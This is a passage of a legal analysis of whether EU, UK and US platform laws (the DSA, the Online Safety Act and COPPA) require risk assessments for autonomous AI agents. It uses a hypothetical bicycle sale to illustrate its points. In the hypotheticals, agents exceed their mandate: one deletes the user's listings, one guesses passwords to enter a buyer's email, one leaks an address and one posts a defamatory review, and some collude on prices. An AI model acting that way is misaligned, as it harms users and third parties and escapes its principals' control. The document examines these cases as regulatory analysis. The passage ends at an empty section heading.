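# Do online platform risk-assessment duties reach autonomous AI agents? The EU Digital Services Act, the UK Online Safety Act and COPPA

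## What is an agent's action, and what do the three laws ask for?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking steps in other software, such as browsing, posting, buying or running code, with little or no human approval of each step. Three laws written with websites and apps in mind now bear on such systems. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or spread what other people put online. The UK's Online Safety Act covers search engines and services on which users come across one another's content. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and the Rule that implements it (together, COPPA) govern the personal data that online services collect from children under 13. The US Act, the oldest of the three, passed in 1998 and the UK Act, the newest, passed in 2023, before agents were an ordinary consumer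 product.

### From answering to acting

A chatbot replies to what its user types, and the reply stays in the conversation until the user does something with it. Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, reports that 54% of UK adults use AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, up from 31% in 2024. An agent goes further: it uses live information in a loop of planning and acting to complete a task of several steps, often by calling on other programs. Searching the web does not by itself make a chatbot an agent. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, explains that many assistants also fetch live information.

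*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits of agents. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without asking about each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper treats autonomy as a range, from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that need none. For platform law, the most relevant trait is that agents change things outside themselves, because that is where other people can get hurt.

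Suppose Anna wants to sell a bicycle. If she asks a chatbot for help, it writes a description and suggests a price, and she posts the listing herself. If she asks an agent, it writes the listing and posts it on an online marketplace under her account. It then messages potential buyers, agrees a price with one of them, takes his payment and gives him Anna's address so he can collect the bicycle. The agent may do all this without Anna approving anything after her first request.

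An agent action is a step that changes something outside the conversation between the agent and its user. Posting the listing, messaging buyers, taking the money and sending the address are all agent actions. Drafting the listing and comparing the prices of other bicycles are not, because they leave the marketplace unchanged.

Content, by contrast, is what someone says, writes or shows. Actions and content often overlap, but a rough way to separate them is to ask whether deleting the words would undo the harm. If the listing describes an aluminium frame as carbon fibre, the false sentence is content and posting it is an action, and the marketplace can stop most of the damage by taking the listing down. But if the agent charges the buyer twice, deleting the receipt won't return the money, because the receipt's wording didn't cause the harm.

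The address is harder to classify. It is a line of text, accurate and lawful to write down. Sending it to the buyer completes the sale, but sending it to a former partner whom Anna is avoiding puts her in danger. A moderator who read both messages could not tell which one was harmful. The harm depends on who receives the address, and deleting the message afterwards does not make the recipient forget it.

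This matters for regulation because many familiar platform safety measures work on content. Moderators remove it, ranking systems demote it, and age checks keep children away from it. Some of these measures also work after the fact, and agents leave less time to intervene. The DRCF notes that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes it hard for the user to follow the process.

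### Five kinds of harm and four forms of deployment

Anna's sale can go wrong in more ways than these. Sorted by what the agent does, the harms fall into five kinds:

- Publishing: the agent posts harmful material. It answers a low offer with a public review that falsely calls the buyer a thief.
- Transaction: the agent buys, sells or deletes wrongly. It accepts 40 euros for a bicycle worth 400, or tidies Anna's account after the sale and deletes her other listings.
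- Intrusion: the agent enters a system without permission. The buyer stops replying, so it tries passwords until it gets into his email account and finds his telephone number.
- Disclosure: the agent passes on personal data, as with the address. The DRCF gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox and shares login details or confidential emails with the wrong people.
- Coordination: many agents cause harm together. Thousands of sellers' agents, each with an innocent instruction to get a good price, settle on the same high figure. The DRCF warns that agents may learn to coordinate in this way even if no developer intended it, and that a network can behave harmfully while every agent in it looks benign.

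A single step can be two kinds of action, as when the agent puts Anna's address in the public listing, which is both publishing and disclosure. Sorting actions is still useful because the law that applies often depends on the action and has little to do with how the software works inside. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal profile depends on the field it operates in, its external actions and the people whose rights those actions affect. Their table of common agents lists the DSA for a customer-service agent if it works on a platform, and for a marketing agent if it publishes on platforms. The table does not list the DSA for agents that write code, screen job applicants or process invoices, although most of these agents share the same basic design.

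The other half of the picture is who runs the agent. The agent provider is the company that offers the agent to users. The host site is the website or platform on which the agent acts, and usually a different company runs it. Anna could get her agent in any of four forms:

| Form of deployment | Anna's sale | Agent provider | Host site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inside a large search engine or platform | The marketplace's own selling assistant handles everything | The marketplace | The marketplace, as long as the agent stays on it |
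| Standalone assistant | An AI company's assistant signs in to the marketplace as Anna | The AI company | The marketplace |
| Agent that a business builds on a bought model | A bicycle shop sells on Anna's behalf with an agent that runs on another company's model | The shop | The marketplace |
| Open-source software on the user's own machine | Anna downloads a free agent and runs it on her laptop | Perhaps nobody, since Anna runs it herself | The marketplace |

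The company that supplies the model for the bicycle shop's agent appears in none of the columns. Nannini and colleagues stress that the agent provider and the model provider may be separate legal entities with separate obligations. The laptop version is also awkward, because all three laws place their duties on whoever provides or operates a service, and the volunteers who publish an agent's code may not be running one.

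### What each law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) binds providers of intermediary services offered in the EU, wherever the provider is based, but only the largest services have to assess systemic risk. These are the very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission, the EU's executive. ChatGPT joined them in August 2026, the first AI chatbot to do so (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). Article 34 requires their providers to identify and assess systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of the service. It lists four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy and consumer protection; negative effects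 on civic discourse, elections and public security; and negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Providers must repeat the assessment every year and before they deploy a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 requires them to mitigate the risks they find, and independent auditors check their compliance annually. The Commission enforces these duties and can fine a provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can add daily penalties if the provider does not comply with a decision.

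The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* sets no such size threshold for its basic duties. It covers user-to-user services, where users may encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared, and search services, which let people search more than one website or database. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), explains that the service must have links with the UK. Each provider must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" illegal content risk assessment, and must assess again before making any significant change to the service's design or operation. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) allows three months from launch for the first assessment. For a user-to-user service, section 9 of the Act requires the provider to consider how likely users are to encounter illegal content and how likely someone is to use the service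 to commit or facilitate a priority offence. Priority offences are crimes that the Act lists for special attention, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse offences. For a search service, section 26 limits the assessment to illegal content that users may encounter through search. Providers must then take proportionate measures against the risks, and services that children are likely to use have further duties to protect them from harmful material. Ofcom enforces the Act and can ask a court to order others to block a service. Schedule 13 sets the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

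COPPA is a data rule, not a risk-assessment regime. The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (2013) applies to operators of commercial websites and online services aimed at children under 13, and to any other operator with actual knowledge that it is collecting or maintaining a child's personal information. They must tell parents what they collect and obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting, using or disclosing the information. They must also let parents review and delete the data, and may keep it only as long as the original purpose reasonably requires. The Rule does require a yearly risk assessment, but it covers only threats to the confidentiality, security and integrity of the children's data that the operator has collected. Amendments made in 2025 added this requirement and became enforceable on 22 April 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online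 Privacy in 2026* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is the main enforcer. It can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, the level it set in January 2025, so the total can rise with the number of children affected.

The DSA covers more than bad content, so it should not be grouped with the UK Act as a content law. Only one of its four groups of risk concerns illegal content as such, and the EU defines that broadly to include information relating to illegal products, services and activities. The Commission's enforcement has been similarly broad. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, reports that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 for not properly assessing the risk of illegal products on its site, and fined AliExpress €550 million on similar grounds in July. In preliminary findings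 against TikTok, the Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, which are design features it could object to even if every video on the service were lawful.

Most of the UK Act concerns what users may encounter, although Ofcom's *Annex 2 legal framework* describes the duties as covering "illegal content and activity", and the section 9 question about priority offences covers more than text and images. A DSA assessment could include a harm like Anna's double charge under consumer protection, if the marketplace is a designated service. Under the UK Act, someone would first have to connect the charge with illegal content or a priority offence. COPPA would be relevant only if one of the companies involved had collected personal information from a child.

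### Three questions for each law

The four UK regulators agree in the DRCF paper that AI agents do not fall outside existing UK regimes. But the paper is not a statement of policy, and it says only that Ofcom will take account of the risks from agents "where agentic AI falls within scope" of its regimes. That leaves open which agents are in scope, and the EU and US laws leave the same question open. Whether a law reaches a particular agent depends on the answers to three questions.

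Anna's agent could do exactly the same things as part of a designated platform, as a separate product that fits none of the legal definitions, or as a program on her laptop, so its actions alone don't show whether the service is covered.

A law can cover a service without requiring anyone to assess the risk of a particular harm, such as a bicycle being sold for a tenth of its price.

The duty may not fall on the company able to prevent the harm. Suppose the AI company's standalone assistant sends Anna's address to the wrong person through the marketplace's message system, and only the marketplace is a covered service. The marketplace has to assess the risk, but it can see only an ordinary message from Anna's account. The AI company could have made the assistant ask Anna before giving out an address, but it may have no duty to consider the risk.

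## When is an AI agent part of a service the EU's Digital Services Act covers?

The DSA sorts online services by what they do with information, and a provider's duties depend on its service's category. A company that offers an AI agent has duties under the DSA only if the agent is part of a service in one of those categories. The company has to assess systemic risk only if the Commission has also designated that service as very large.

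### The definitions in Article 3

Under Article 2(2), the Digital Services Act covers only intermediary services, its widest category of service. Article 3(g) lists three kinds. A "mere conduit" service transmits information that a user provides, or gives access to a network. A "caching" service keeps temporary copies of information so that it reaches other users faster. A "hosting" service consists of "the storage of information provided by, and at the request of" a user.

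Article 3(i) defines an online platform as a hosting service that, at a user's request, "stores and disseminates information to the public". "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people. A marketplace that shows Anna's bicycle listing to every visitor is therefore an online platform, while an email service that carries her message to one buyer is not. The definition also excludes public posting that is a minor feature of another service and cannot work without it, such as the comments section of an online newspaper.

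Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and that "returns results in any format". A chatbot's written answer can therefore count as a result, just as a list of links does.

Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service, but search engines are not among the three kinds listed in Article 3(g). Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries, and users implicitly ask for this when they search. They add that the DSA repeatedly groups search engines with platforms, which are hosts by definition. Other scholars disagree about the category, but the Commission still designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing.

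Agents are harder to fit into these definitions, which all assume that the information comes from someone other than the provider, either a user or an existing website. An agent produces its own text and then acts. When Anna tells her agent to sell the bicycle, her instruction is information she supplies, and the agent provider may well store it. But the agent writes the listing, and the marketplace stores it and shows it to the public. Agreeing a price and taking a payment are neither storage nor search. Sending Anna's address does transmit information she supplied, which is a little like what a mere conduit does, but a network operator doesn't decide what to send or who should get it.

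Lorente and Gardhouse report that Hacker, Engel and Mauer raised a version of this objection about chatbots in 2023, arguing that a chatbot is not a host because the model, not the user, produces the text. Hacker and colleagues relied on an EU court ruling about eBay, which held that a company can lose its host status if it gives up its neutral position, for example by promoting its users' offers. A company whose software writes the content is even more involved. Lorente and Gardhouse accept the point for a model's outputs but base their own case on users' prompts. They argue that prompts are information from the user and that ChatGPT has to store them to keep a conversation going.

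This may well make OpenAI a host of prompts, but it does little to bring agents under the risk-assessment duty. Article 33 lets the Commission designate only online platforms and online search engines, and a company that only stores its users' private instructions is neither. The provider of an agent that carries out tasks without searching the web or publishing anything for its users could have 100 million EU users and still owe no systemic-risk assessment.

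Most agents are part of a larger product, though, and the DSA may cover just part of that product. Under Recital 29, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, an intermediary service may form part of another service, and its classification "depends solely on its technical functionalities", which may change over time. Under Recital 15, if the DSA covers only some of a company's services, its rules apply only to those. Whether the DSA covers an agent inside a product such as ChatGPT therefore depends on where one service ends and the next begins.

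### Why the Commission designated ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The comparable figures are 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, which until then were the only two services in the category (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). OpenAI's figure covers only ChatGPT's search function, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. That function had 120.4 million monthly users in the six months to September 2025, according to Lorente and Gardhouse.

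The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes, "Hence, ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The Commission uses "hybrid service" to mean one that combines a function that fits one of the DSA's categories with functions that may not. Web search brings ChatGPT into the search engine category, but this explanation leaves open whether the rest of the product is also covered.

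ChatGPT's search function was fairly easy to classify. It takes questions on any subject, looks for live web pages and returns a summary with links. Some websites block it, but Lorente and Gardhouse point out that Google does not index every page either, and the words "in principle" allow for this. They also cite a recital of the EU's AI Act, according to which a chatbot can be an online search engine if it searches the web and uses the results in its answer. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that since 2024 both the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general obligations for search engines.

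The designation added the stricter duties for very large services. These apply four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The Commission gives that date as January 2027, and OpenAI must complete its first systemic-risk assessment by then. It must also give approved researchers access to data. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, will help the Commission supervise the service because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland.

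The scope of the designation matters for agents because designated providers must assess critical new features before deploying them. In *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, the law firm Slaughter and May expects this duty to be a heavy burden for AI companies, whose products change quickly. OpenAI may have to assess a new shopping agent before launch if the designation extends to ChatGPT's agent functions, but if it covers only search, the DSA does not require OpenAI to consider what the agent might wrongly buy.

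### Search function, whole product or related system?

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the narrow view that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses. On this view, if ChatGPT acted as an agent and bought a bicycle for a user, the designation would cover the search for bicycles but not the payment.

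The best evidence for the narrow view is the Commission's treatment of WhatsApp seven months earlier. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) also calls WhatsApp a "hybrid service", but it bases the designation only on Channels, a feature that lets people broadcast updates to a wide audience and that had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU. WhatsApp's private messages, it says, remain "explicitly excluded" from the definition of an online platform. Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th very large online platform by DSA* reports that the Commission ran a technical check to separate users of open channels from users of private messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe a similar division at Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging.

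If the Commission followed the same method with ChatGPT, it would treat search like Channels and exclude the agent functions, as it excluded private messaging. The user count supports this reading, since OpenAI declared only its search users and the Commission designated ChatGPT on that number.

The comparison with WhatsApp is weaker than it looks. Recital 14 of the DSA excludes private messaging from the definition of an online platform, but the DSA has no such exclusion for AI chat or agents. When the Commission designated WhatsApp, it also stated which part of the service was covered and which was not, and it did not do this for ChatGPT. WhatsApp users can tell a channel from a private chat, whereas ChatGPT automatically determines when to search the web. Lorente and Gardhouse, relying on press coverage, report that it searches for 46% of queries. The answer to a single request may therefore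 come from the web, the model's training, or both.

*Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, argued for designation six months before it happened. They say the Commission should judge a service by what it does, not how it is built. They reason that a chatbot that searches is a search engine, because people use chatbots to find information on the web and Article 3(j) accepts results in any format. In support, they cite the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X €120 million, which took a "functional approach" to the word "provider". They also see ChatGPT as a host, because it stores users' feedback to personalise its results.

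The conclusion has held up better than some of the steps in the argument for it. The X decision was about who provides a service, not what kind of service it is. A company that keeps feedback to improve its product is not obviously storing it at the user's request. Article 33 mentions only the type of service and the number of users as grounds for designation, although the three argue that a service's systemic risks are a reason to designate it. The duty to assess those risks applies only after designation.

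The functional approach can weaken the case for covering agents as well as support it. Schaal and colleagues write that ChatGPT meets the definition of a host when its search function "is separated from its other features", so their argument already treats the product's features separately. If classification follows function, software that pays for a bicycle is performing a payment, even if the same product also searches the web.

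Lorente and Gardhouse propose extending the DSA's reach by treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and online platform, counting all its users towards the threshold, and requiring OpenAI to assess the risks of both sides. The search side would include answers that ChatGPT gives without going online, because a model trained on much of the internet stores knowledge somewhat like an index. The platform side rests mainly on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Their makers can list them publicly for any registered user to find and use, so a custom GPT resembles a public post more closely than a private prompt does.

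Lorente and Gardhouse's argument about custom GPTs is the stronger of the two, and it could matter for agents because someone could publish a custom GPT that carries out tasks. But they acknowledge that OpenAI has not published EU user numbers for custom GPTs, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they would reach 45 million. The Commission also designated ChatGPT only as a search engine. The DSA's wording is a problem for the index argument. Article 3(q) counts people as users of a search engine if they see "information indexed and presented" on it, but a model's trained parameters do not hold a list of websites, and the model usually cannot trace a fact from its training to the page it came from.

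Their article quotes OpenAI's plan for a service in which agents are constantly "using different tools and authentication, payment, data transfer", and describes this as the direction in which search has long been developing. An agent that finds and summarises information does fit that history, but payment doesn't, because a person paying for a bicycle is no longer searching for one. If the search engine category covered every task that begins with a question, it would cover most software.

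Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way to bring ChatGPT's chat function into the risk assessment without a new category. The assessment under Article 34(1) covers a designated service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as a related system of ChatGPT's search engine. Even if it is not one, they argue, OpenAI must still examine how its model selects, ranks and cites sources, because this shapes the search results that people receive.

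They make the argument for chat, but it can be extended to agents. The same model may run the search and carry out the purchase, and the user sees a single product. The Commission has lent support to this argument by announcing that designation gives it powers to investigate the functionalities behind a service and, "where applicable, any related system". PPC Land observes that the boundary between ChatGPT's assistant, web search, memory and advertising is not fixed.

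Article 3 does not define "related system", and a broad reading could undo the limits elsewhere in the law. WhatsApp's private messages share an app, an account and a company with Channels. If that were enough to make them a related system, the Commission's separation of the two would have little effect. Under Article 34(2), providers must consider factors including recommender systems, content moderation and advertising systems, all of which help run or fund the service. A checkout agent uses the search engine's results, but the search engine would work just as well without the agent.

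The wording supports the broad reading most strongly when an agent acts on the results of a search. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to find and buy a good second-hand bicycle, and it picks a fraudulent seller. The choice of seller came from the search function, so the loss stems at least partly from how a designated service works or is used. If ChatGPT instead deletes a contract while tidying the user's inbox, no web search has contributed to the harm. OpenAI would have to assess that risk only if the whole product were covered, or if an agent counted as a related system merely because it shares a model and an interface with the search engine.

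Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has publicly settled the matter. The Commission did not mention agents when it announced the designation. OpenAI said it was preparing to meet the additional requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). While the Commission was still considering the designation, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that large language models needed review on a "case-by-case basis", according to the news site PYMNTS. A court could eventually rule on the point. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations in the EU courts, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The Commission could settle it sooner by telling OpenAI what it expects to find in the first risk assessment.

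### The four forms of deployment

The DSA most clearly covers an agent that is built into a large search engine or platform. If the marketplace in Anna's sale is a designated platform and its own selling assistant writes the listing and messages buyers there, the assistant is part of how the platform functions. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's position from October 2025 that the DSA could apply to a large AI model once a company builds it into a designated service. In line with this position, the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into Grok, the chatbot on the designated platform X.

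Coverage becomes less certain once the agent leaves the platform. For example, a search engine's built-in agent might find a bicycle and then buy it on an independent shop's website, which raises the same difficulty as ChatGPT's purchases. A designation also doesn't cover everything the company owns. If the company behind a designated search engine offers a separate assistant app, the designation doesn't cover the app under Recital 15 unless the app is part of the search service or one of that service's related systems.

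ChatGPT was the first standalone assistant to come under the Commission's direct supervision, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026). If Anna uses a different assistant, there may be no designated service on the agent's side of the sale. An assistant that searches the open web probably already meets the definition of an online search engine, and Burges Salmon expects providers of such assistants to study the ChatGPT decision closely. Until the Commission designates such an assistant, its provider has only the general obligations, such as publishing its EU user numbers every six months. An assistant that works only inside a user's accounts, reading email and filling in forms, doesn't meet the search engine definition. It might count as a host of the user's stored instructions, but the Commission could not designate it on that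 basis.

The bicycle shop that sells for Anna with an agent built on a bought model is further from the DSA's categories. It sells bicycles and doesn't store information for the public or offer web search. Under Article 2(2), a service that is not an intermediary service stays outside the DSA even if the company provides it through one. Listing the bicycle on a designated marketplace therefore doesn't make the shop's agent a designated service. If the shop let other people publish listings on its website, it would be running an online platform, though almost certainly one with far fewer than 45 million users.

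The company that supplied the model is no easier to bring under the Act. The Commission designated ChatGPT, the product that people use to search. Even if OpenAI supplied the model, that designation would not cover the shop's agent, which is a different product with a different provider. To be covered, the supplier would need to offer the shop an intermediary service of its own. Storing the shop's files might qualify as hosting, but it would not lead to designation, because the supplier would not be spreading the files to the public.

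If Anna's agent is open-source software running on her own laptop, there may be no service to classify. The DSA applies to services that a provider normally offers for payment, at a distance and at a user's individual request, and a program that Anna runs herself meets none of these conditions. The website where she downloaded it may be a hosting service or an online platform, but it hosts the program's code and takes no part in the sale. If the program sends its requests to a company's remote model, that company does provide Anna with a service at a distance, but the service would still have to fit one of the definitions in Article 3. The marketplace is then the only service in the sale that the Commission is likely to have designated.

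## Which agent harms must an EU systemic-risk assessment cover?

If the marketplace where Anna sells her bicycle is a designated platform and its built-in selling assistant is part of the service, the marketplace must assess the assistant's systemic risks. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA name broad groups of risk. They don't mention AI agents, mistaken purchases or break-ins, so the provider has to work out which of the five kinds of agent harm belong in those groups.

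### What makes a risk systemic

Article 34(1) covers risks in the EU that stem from the design or functioning of a service and its related systems, or from "the use made of their services". The risk that the marketplace's own assistant sells bicycles too cheaply stems from how the service functions. If strangers' agents fill the marketplace with fake listings, that risk stems from use, and the marketplace must assess it even though it didn't build those agents.

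The four groups of risk are (1) illegal content; (2) fundamental rights; (3) civic discourse, elections and public security; and (4) gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being. The second covers "in particular" human dignity, private and family life, personal data, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection.

Only the first group mentions content. The last three cover foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. The list of rights in the second group is open, because "in particular" introduces examples and Recital 81 adds "including but not limited to". The right to property and the freedom to conduct a business, which are also in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, could therefore count.

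The DSA doesn't define "systemic". In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) infer from Recital 80 that illegal content or activity must spread to pose a systemic risk, so an isolated illegal act on a platform is not enough. But the recital mentions rapid and wide spread only as an example of when a risk may be significant, and it covers only the first group of risks, those from illegal content and activity.

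An agent's mistakes can reach many people without anyone sharing them. If the marketplace's assistant handles a million sales a month and badly misprices one in every thousand, it costs a thousand sellers money each month. Customer service can deal with a single bad sale, but a flaw on that scale could reasonably count as a systemic risk.

Specialists disagree about how tightly to define "systemic risk". Jóźwiak's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* describes a March 2025 workshop where one proposal was to assess risks against narrow benchmarks, while many participants preferred an open definition. Benchmarks would make compliance easier to check, but an open definition leaves room for harms that lawmakers didn't foresee, such as those from AI agents. Some participants hoped that the EU's Court of Justice would clarify the term, but others pointed out that the court tends to be vague about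 fundamental rights.

Practice can also add to the list of systemic risks. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* traces how this happened with disinformation, which isn't mentioned in Articles 34 and 35 and appears only as an example in the recitals. Commission guidelines, a code of conduct and years of expert discussion made it one of the best-established systemic risks. Agent harms could become established in the same way, but the paper warns that the companies are the first to decide what counts as a risk.

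### When an action involves illegal content

The first group covers illegal content, which Article 3(h) defines as information that breaks the law in itself or in relation to an activity, such as selling a product. Hate speech is illegal in itself. An accurate photograph of a bicycle with a price underneath is illegal content if the bicycle is stolen, because selling it is illegal.

Recital 12 of the Digital Services Act gives further examples of illegal content, including online stalking, the sale of counterfeit goods and sales that infringe consumer protection law. Under the same recital, an eyewitness video of a crime is not illegal content merely because it shows a crime, provided that sharing the video is lawful. Information connected to illegal activity is therefore illegal content only if the law also makes the information illegal.

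The definition of illegal content could cover much of what agents do, because software acts by sending information. Recital 12 covers information "irrespective of its form", so someone could argue that an order for a banned product, or even a guessed password, is illegal content. But Article 34 refers to the dissemination of illegal content, and few people would say that typing a password into a login page disseminates it, since it reaches only the server that checks it.

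Recital 80 supports a position between these two. It places illegal activities, such as the sale of prohibited goods, in the first group alongside illegal posts. Hacker and colleagues read it the same way. On this reading, the assessment would cover an assistant that lists counterfeit helmets or buys banned fireworks through the marketplace, but not one that sells a 400-euro bicycle for 40 euros, because that sale is a bad bargain but legal.

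### Harmful posts and "automated exploitation"

Harm from publishing is the easiest of the five to classify. If the assistant posts a review that falsely calls a buyer a thief, the review may be illegal under national defamation law and may also affect the buyer's private life. The assessment would have to consider how often the assistant produces such reviews and how many people see them.

Article 34(2) also requires providers to analyse how "intentional manipulation" influences the four groups of risk, "including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". The DSA comes closest to describing agents in this provision and in Recital 84, which mentions fake accounts, bots and "other automated or partially automated behaviours".

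Automated exploitation is a factor that can worsen the four listed groups of risk, not a fifth group. Under the article, it is also a form of intentional manipulation, which clearly includes a fraudster running a thousand agents to post fake reviews. If Anna's agent insults a buyer without her asking, that isn't intentional manipulation unless her decision to use an agent counts as intent.

An accidental insult can still belong in the assessment, because the duty also covers risks from a service's functioning and ordinary use. The phrase is useful mainly because it makes automated behaviour by outsiders the host site's concern. The European Commission applied this idea in December 2026, when its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticised Meta for lacking adequate measures to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam advertisements,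 "often in an automated way".

### Is a wrong purchase a consumer-protection risk?

A mistaken but lawful sale is covered only if it fits one of the other groups, most obviously consumer protection. If the marketplace offers Anna an assistant that is supposed to get a good price, and the assistant repeatedly accepts a tenth of an item's value, the marketplace is giving consumers a defective service. The same argument applies to an assistant that buys the wrong product or signs people up for subscriptions they didn't want.

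One objection is that Article 38 of the Charter requires EU policies to ensure a high level of consumer protection but doesn't give every shopper a right to a sensible purchase. On this view, Article 34 covers practices that weaken consumer protection generally, such as hiding who the seller is. The second objection is that consumer law protects private individuals who deal with businesses, so it covers Anna when she uses the marketplace's assistant but not a bicycle shop that loses money through the same assistant.

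The first objection is weak when the flaw is repeated. Article 34 requires providers to consider consumer protection, and a provider can hardly do so while ignoring consumers who lose money through the provider's own product. The second objection is stronger, because the shop would need to rely on another right, such as property or the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 34 names neither. The right to property might also help if the assistant deletes Anna's other listings, although it would be easier to argue for deleted files that she had paid for.

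The TikTok case supports the view that a systemic risk can exist without illegal content. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design could push people into "autopilot mode" by continually rewarding them with new videos. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the DSA makes platforms responsible for "the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

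The Commission has since repeated this approach. PPC Land reports nearly identical findings against Meta in July, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system. All of these findings are preliminary, and TikTok called the February one "categorically false" and promised to challenge it. They are only partly comparable to an agent that wastes money, because recitals 81 and 83 specifically mention design that causes addictive behaviour but not an assistant that buys the wrong thing, which no other recital mentions either.

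The Meta case about scam advertisements fills part of this gap. The European Commission objected that the advertisements exposed users to "a risk of severe financial losses", so losing money can be part of a systemic risk. But those losses began with deceptive advertisements, which are content, whereas the TikTok finding involves design without illegal content. Neither case covers an assistant that loses people's money through lawful transactions, which would combine financial loss with design that involves no illegal content.

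Combining these two points is still a small step. If a service's design can create a systemic risk and users' financial losses matter, it would be odd to exclude losses that the design causes directly. A marketplace that left its assistant's mistaken sales out of its assessment would be relying more on the absence of a Commission case covering such losses than on the text of Article 34.

### Leaked addresses

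Disclosure fits Article 34 better than any other harm except publishing. The article's list of fundamental rights includes personal data and private life, and Article 34(2) requires providers to consider their "data related practices". Nothing limits the fundamental-rights group to the service's users, so disclosing the buyer's telephone number matters as much as disclosing Anna's address.

If the assistant sends Anna's address to a former partner she is avoiding, the harm may also fall under gender-based violence or physical and mental well-being. A scan for illegal content would miss such a message, so the provider would have to examine how the assistant determines who may receive an address and whether a stranger can prompt it to reveal one.

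Article 34 explicitly names the right to the protection of personal data. A provider could object that Recital 10 leaves that protection to the EU's data protection rules alone, but a duty to look for risks can exist alongside rules on how companies may use data. The EU's data protection authorities seem to agree. According to PPC Land, their joint guidelines confirm that a provider that finds a systemic risk will often also have to carry out a separate data protection impact assessment.

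### Break-ins at other companies

Intrusion is the hardest harm to classify, because none of the systemic-risk groups explicitly includes unauthorised access to a computer. Suppose the marketplace's assistant can't reach a buyer and guesses passwords until it gets into his email account, which another company runs. The marketplace could argue that this is a crime against a different service, and that its assessment covers only its own service.

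Article 34 requires the risk to stem from the designated service but doesn't require the damage to happen there, so it doesn't support such a strict division. The Meta case supports this reading too. Meta was responsible for assessing the harm from scam advertisements, even though the advertisements typically sent people to a fraudulent webpage, where the scammers encouraged them to enter their payment details.

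The email break-in therefore belongs in the assessment because of its effects on two of the listed rights, since the assistant reads private messages and takes personal data. Recital 80 adds some support by including the misuse of services for criminal offences in the first group, but that phrase fits a criminal who uses the assistant better than an assistant that breaks in by itself.

The argument is weaker when a break-in affects nobody's personal data. If the assistant enters a bicycle manufacturer's server and copies a price list, the manufacturer suffers a business loss, which the provider would have to connect to property or the freedom to conduct a business. A break-in at a hospital or power company could threaten public security, which is in the third group. Recital 82 repeats that group's wording without explaining it, so it is unclear how serious the threat would have to be. Article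 34 also covers only systemic risks in the EU, so it may not cover a break-in whose only victim is a company outside the EU.

Outsiders who direct their agents to guess the passwords of marketplace accounts are deliberately exploiting the service by automated means. The DSA's instructions to a designated service are therefore clearer about agents that attack it than about its own agent attacking somebody else.

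### Many agents acting together

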